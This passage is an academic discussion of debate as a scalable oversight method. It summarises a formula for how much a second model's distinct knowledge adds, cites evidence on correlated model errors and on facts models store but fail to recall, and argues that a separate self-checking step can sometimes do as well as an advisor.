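Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, proves a version of the claim that an advisor with the same knowledge is useless. Young represents each model's knowledge as a set of directions in a space of possible outputs, and scores an output by how far it points in a preferred direction. Let *K* be the best score that the stronger model can reach alone, and let η measure the relevant knowledge that only the other model has. Debate then improves the best score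 by

√(*K*² + η²) − *K*

With *K* = 0.8, the gain is 0.2 if η is 0.6, but only 0.006 if η is 0.1. If η is zero, there is no gain, and a single model that checks its own answers does just as well.

Young describes this last case as two models that share a training corpus, but the proof requires them to have identical sets of directions. Models trained on the same corpus could differ because of their size, their later training or chance. But these differences may be small, since even models from different companies make correlated errors. Nee and colleagues estimate that seven such models are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

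The formula also compares the best answers that models can reach, while the agent acts on its default answer. If the agent has learned the safety bulletins but repeats the handbooks, an advisor can correct it without knowing anything the agent doesn't. Young's reasoning implies that the agent could also correct itself with a separate checking step. The benefit comes from re-examining the answer in a different way, which doesn't require a second model.

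Calderon and colleagues provide evidence that models store much more than they express. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the tested facts, but they could not recall 25 to 33 percent without thinking. So when two models both fail to give an answer, both may have learned it, and an advisor that thinks longer or checks a list of options may recover it.

This reply is strongest for facts that many texts state and few dispute. Developers probably give Wikipedia extra weight in training, so models may be less likely to have stored a limit that appears only in a few safety bulletins. The reply doesn't apply to universally wrong beliefs, because a model can't have stored an answer that no text gives.
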